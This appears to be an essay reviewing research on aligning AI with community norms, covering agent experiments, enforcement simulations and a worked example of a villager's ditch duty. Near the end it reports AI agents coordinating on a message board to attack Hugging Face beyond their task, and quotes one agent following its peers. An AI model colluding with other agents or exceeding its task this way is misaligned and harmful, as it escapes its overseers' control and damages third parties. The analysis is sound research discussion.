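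Some newcomers had an extra component, a normative module, which predicted whether the community and each chieftain would criticise an action. It gave more weight to chieftains whose views matched the community's. With five other agents present, these newcomers almost completely stopped obeying the chieftain everyone ignored, while newcomers without the module often went on obeying. When there were several chieftains, newcomers with the module followed the right one at least 90% of the time. However, the experiment included only three runs of each version, and the other agents' criticism sometimes stated the rule outright.

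Real communities are often less helpful. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in which the only penalty was silence. A newcomer running on a small model tried to answer expert-level questions and could improve its answers by debating them with two established agents. Those agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden rule, and otherwise replied "No response." There were 48 of these rules, such as including a star or replacing "because" with an invented word.

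Newcomers that only remembered their last ten debates rarely followed the rule, even when they used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. Newcomers did better with a module that used the established agents' messages to edit the newcomer's own before sending it. With the simplest module, which just made the message resemble the others, newcomers followed the rule about 61% of the time on average. Success depended heavily on the type of rule. Agents followed rules requiring small insertions, such as symbols, 61% of the time, but rules requiring a word an exact number of times only 17% of the time. With one model, they followed a rule to begin messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the same rule for "zorbax" only 2% of the time.

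The researchers then gave the established agents habits that nobody enforced. For instance, if the rule is to include a smiley, one agent might also write everything in lower case. Newcomers that followed the rule better also copied more of these habits. Copying everything may be reasonable, since it gets a newcomer into the debate and has no downside for it. Children also copy pointless actions, but less often when copying has a downside.

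So Wynn and colleagues made it a disadvantage to copy everything. They limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. A newcomer that understood the rule would drop the sonnet and keep the smiley, but accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply with nearly every module and model. The researchers infer that the newcomers kept copying and ran out of space. Most of the models were small, and stronger ones might do better. But the model that had been best at following single rules also lost more than half of its accuracy and rule-following, so being better at imitation had not made it more selective.

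### One request under four kinds of alignment

Suppose ten households take turns clearing the village ditch on Saturdays. Jon asks an assistant to help him miss his turn without anyone noticing.

An assistant that serves only its user writes Jon a convincing story about a bad back. Jon gets his Saturday free, but if all ten households make excuses, the ditch floods.

An assistant that combines many people's preferences may do no better, because the result depends on which preferences its developers ask about. All ten households might want their own assistants to help them skip their turn, even if all ten would rather live in a village with a clear ditch. Social dilemmas usually have this structure, and adding up preferences doesn't show which ones to ask about.

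An assistant with a written constitution may refuse to lie to the neighbours, but it can't learn from a general document whether Jon is doing anything wrong by staying at home. That depends on the village's rules, which may excuse anyone with a sick child or let people pay for a replacement.

An assistant aligned with the community would try to find out which excuses the village accepts and who decides. If people may swap Saturdays as long as they tell the organiser, it could offer to write to Mara asking to swap.

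However, this last answer depends on compliance. If an assistant is merely competent and correctly predicts that nobody will notice Jon's absence, it has no penalty to avoid and no reason to refuse. Predicting punishment can help it learn the village's rule, but developers would still have to train it to follow the rule when nobody would notice a breach. They would then be choosing a value in advance, and Hadfield criticises putting values into models. Her best reply is that a single commitment to follow a community's rules lets the community decide what those rules are.

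Developers already ask their models to do more than serve the user. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes instructions to weigh harms to third parties and society. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has included the interests of people outside the conversation since its first version in 2024. Either document would give a model grounds for refusing to help Jon deceive his neighbours. Hadfield's main disagreement with this practice is over who decides what Jon owes his neighbours.

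### Institutions that software can consult

Jon's assistant can suggest that he ask the organiser, but an AI agent that buys thousands of products for a retailer can't consult a committee about every order. Some of those orders raise awkward questions. In the paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, for example, a local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier that opposed his re-election.

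The paper proposes "Model Specification Institutions" for such cases. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write standards, produce examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, and answer questions from agents as the agents work. A retailers' association could set one up to stop its members' agents from giving in to political pressure, and a state could run one that checks whether a court order is valid. Developers would not choose the people on these bodies. ICML's *Alignment is social*, the abstract of an earlier version of Hadfield's talk, also calls for true jury procedures to oversee what models do.

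Juries are slow, so the proposal allows agents to consult a model that predicts what a jury would decide, and real juries would regularly check its predictions. This is again a stored model of human judgments. It would be more up to date than a fixed document and have a better claim to legitimacy, but between checks every agent would share the model's mistakes.

### Agents that refuse to trade

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, studied whether norm enforcement by AI agents can last, using a model in which the agents run farms. Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and a farm needs a partner of the other kind to make beer. Each agent has a short written constitution, which its partner can read before deciding whether to trade. An agent can punish its partner only by refusing to trade, which leaves both without beer.

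Each agent then divides its beer between humans and the expansion of its own farm. New farms copy the constitutions of the agents that invested most in expansion, so agents that give more to humans are copied less. This setting is harsher than models of cultural group selection, in which cooperation helps the tribe that practises it, because the agents gain nothing from giving beer to humans.

Suppose some agents give away half their beer and trade with anyone. A selfish agent finds just as many partners and expands twice as fast. The generous agents could adopt a rule against trading with selfish ones, but if nobody checks whether they follow it, an agent can drop the rule and trade more. This is second-order free riding, and a second rule against trading with agents that break the first would have the same problem. Chassang's solution is a rule that agents trade only with others that have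 this same rule, so any agent that drops it loses partners.

Agents with this rule, called norm enforcers, can resist a few selfish invaders but not many. Let u be the share of selfish agents and s the share of beer that enforcers give to humans. Each type ends up trading only with its own kind, so enforcers expand faster if

(1 − s)(1 − u) > u.

With s = 1/2, this holds only while u is below one third. Selfish agents therefore need just over a third of the population to take over, whereas enforcers need more than two-thirds. If constitutions keep changing at random, the population will be selfish most of the time.

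"Pragmatic" norm enforcers avoid this trap by changing their behavior as their share of the population grows. When they are few, they trade with everyone and give nothing away, so they expand as fast as selfish agents. Once they are a majority, they can refuse selfish partners. They start giving only when their majority is large enough (at least two-thirds of the population if they will eventually give half), so they never expand more slowly than selfish agents. In the mathematical model with these two types and very rare mutations, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time.

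Chassang also ran simulations in which the language model GPT-6 Luna made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds and revised their constitutions after each round. These are averages over ten runs for each starting constitution:

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total given to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous, trades with anyone | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
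| Refuses partners who don't share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share than agents with the simpler rule did, but hardly more beer overall, because they turned down so many trades. Pragmatic enforcers turned down about as many trades but gave 25% more beer than norm enforcers, though the evidence for that difference is borderline (P of about 0.05). The pragmatic enforcers' constitution was also less extreme than the mathematical version. They judged how generous others were from their partner's commitments and the previous round's average, and they gave 30% even when their partner had promised nothing.

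Every population became less generous over time, so the pragmatic rule delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Another drawback is that pragmatic agents give less when most other agents have turned selfish, which is when humans have few other sources of help. In this they resemble the conditional punishers in Li and colleagues' experiment, who enforce a norm when others do.

The results also depend on agents being able to read one another's constitutions. In 2025, Hadfield complained that any constitution behind Claude was secret. Chassang notes that Anthropic now provides significant details of Claude's constitution, but that outsiders would struggle to check whether an agent applies it to every decision. The punishment would also stop working if a few large producers no longer needed partners.

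### When groups compete

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason to look beyond the individual user. It distinguishes between using AI as a complement, where the AI makes suggestions and the person writes, and as a substitute, where the AI does most of the writing.

In their model, people try to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short, but occasionally somebody does better, and the next generation copies that person. The researchers assume that AI brings people closer to the expert and makes their results more alike, and that substitution has both effects more strongly. In one of their settings, complementary use cuts the typical shortfall by 20% and the spread by 5%, while substitution halves both. If 100 people copy an expert, with a typical shortfall of 4 and a spread of 1 without AI (illustrative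 numbers), the model's formula gives:

| Use of AI | Average person compared with the expert | Best of the 100 compared with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.4 | +1.2 |
| Complement | −2.7 | +1.7 |
| Substitute | −1.7 | +0.6 |

Using AI as a substitute works best for the average person. But the next generation learns from the best performer, who advances nearly three times as far when using it as a complement. People also copy the AI habits of those who are currently doing better, so substitution takes over when everyone mixes freely.

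Separate groups can reverse this, because groups of complementary users eventually pull ahead and others copy them. In one simulation of 1,000 people in three groups, this happened when people had 85% of their contacts inside their own group. Over 100 runs with different settings, complementary use spread only when that figure was above about 90%. With weaker boundaries, substitution spread in from outside before the advantage could build up.

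Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model of cultural progress lacks strong quantitative support and that long-term evidence on AI's effects is missing. The model also covers skill and variety, not norms or punishment. It supports Hadfield's proposal only on the general point that an assistant can serve each user well while leaving their community worse off. Zhong and colleagues recommend preserving boundaries between organisations and training a variety of specialised models. Strong boundaries would also make it harder to learn which outsiders to trust.

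### When communities disagree

Jon belongs to more than one community. If the hospital where he works moves his shift to a Saturday when he is due to work on the village ditch, an assistant aligned with the village will give him different advice from one aligned with the hospital.

Hadfield and her co-authors reply that societies already have institutions for deciding which group's rules apply. American law lets a religious group shun members who dress immodestly but doesn't let it abuse children. An AI could follow the same order of authority. This is a good answer where such an order exists, but no court settles conflicts between Jon's friends and his family, and countries often reject each other's rulings. In those cases, an assistant could explain the conflict and leave the choice to Jon. Sarkar and colleagues' experiment didn't test this problem, because all the established agents followed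 the same chieftain.

### When communities punish the wrong people

Punishment doesn't always support cooperation. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter had people in 16 cities play a public goods game in which they could pay to punish one another. Participants everywhere punished those who gave little. In some cities, including Muscat and Athens, they also often punished people who had given at least as much as the punisher, which was rare in cities such as Boston and Melbourne. Where this antisocial punishment was common, the chance to punish increased cooperation little or not at all. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak civic norms and a weak rule of law.

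An AI that learned acceptable conduct from punishment alone might conclude that generosity was prohibited in Muscat. Under Hadfield's theory, however, punishment enforces a norm only if it follows a judgment that the group shares, and some of these players were probably taking revenge for having been punished themselves. A competent AI should notice the difference between enforcement and revenge. But Wynn and colleagues' agents couldn't distinguish an enforced rule from one member's habit, which is a much easier task.

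Some groups also sincerely condemn admirable conduct, as when workers shun a colleague who reports a safety violation. When asked about communities with terrible values, Hadfield called this "the human problem" and said it would be undemocratic for researchers to choose good values for everyone. That is a strong argument against letting a few companies settle moral questions, but the colleague is still unprotected unless a wider institution, such as a whistleblower protection law, overrules the workplace.

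AI agents can form bad communities too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated on a message board they had set up, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chassang quotes the reasoning of one agent that recognised the attack was outside its task: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent called the attack clearly unethical and refused. It was right to ignore the group's norms, which the first agent had read accurately. A fixed commitment, which a written constitution can supply, would have been more useful there than normative competence.

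### When norms have to change

An AI that follows today's norms could make them harder to change. Hadfield replies that good institutions let a community change its rules without falling into disorder. Legislatures once let drivers choose whether to wear seat belts and later made wearing them mandatory, and most people adjusted. An AI that checks the current rule whenever it acts would adjust as well.

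Assistants that follow their users may actually slow change more. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a personal assistant that learns its user's values and also pulls the user towards what it has learned. Since it learns with a delay, it pulls people towards their own past. Suppose circumstances change at a steady speed v, the user adapts to them at rate w, the assistant pulls with strength a, and it updates its picture of the user at rate λ. If the user's friends hold the same values, the model's equations imply that the user trails behind circumstances by

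(v/w)(1 + a/λ).

Without the assistant's pull, the gap is v/w. If a equals λ, the gap is 2v/w, and if the assistant then updates half as fast, it is 3v/w. The user may not notice, because people in this model trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date. The model assumes that keeping up with circumstances is beneficial, though the researchers acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes a moral duty.

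Changing a rule also takes people who break it openly or argue against it. If every assistant discouraged this, a community would have fewer chances to discover that a rule had become pointless. The paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute partly addresses this by calling for agents that can distinguish a deliberate challenge to a norm from a mistake and tell the user the possible consequences of the challenge. An assistant like that could decline to help Jon hide but still help him argue at the village meeting that the ditch rota is unfair.

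A harder problem is that AI agents may come to shape the norms they are supposed to follow. A member of Hadfield's audience worried that institutions would drift from human interests once they no longer needed people to run them. She replied that aligning AI with institutions doesn't mean giving it a vote or a seat on a jury. But in her theory, norms depend on what members of a community punish. If AI agents make most purchases and refuse to deal with offenders, their refusals will help determine which rules are enforced.

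*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong et al., 2025) simulates societies in which language-model agents propose norms, vote on them and punish one another. The models differed in how well they sustained cooperation. If a community let AI agents enforce its norms, those norms might therefore come to depend on which company's model it used. Human juries could limit this by deciding what counts as an offence, provided the agents punish only those offences.

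### When a user needs an ally

Sometimes a person needs help against their community. A woman who wants to leave a strict religious group may need to plan in secret, because the group would cut her off from her family if it knew. Her request looks much like Jon's, since she and Jon both want to avoid an obligation without being noticed. An assistant that sided with the group could do her serious harm.

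The best reply is that many communities already provide for such people. Courts let a defendant have a lawyer who argues only for them and keeps their secrets, because one-sided advocacy is part of a fair process. An assistant aligned with those institutions would give the woman confidential advice, because the law of a free country protects her right to leave and overrides her group's rules. It would treat Jon differently because he wants to stay in the village and enjoy a dry house while his neighbours do his share of the digging.

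This reply works only if the woman lives under such a law. If the state punishes people for leaving their religion, every institution above her agrees with the group, and an assistant that followed them would refuse to help her or would even report her. She would be safer with an assistant whose developers had decided in advance that it must never do that, whatever the community around it thought.
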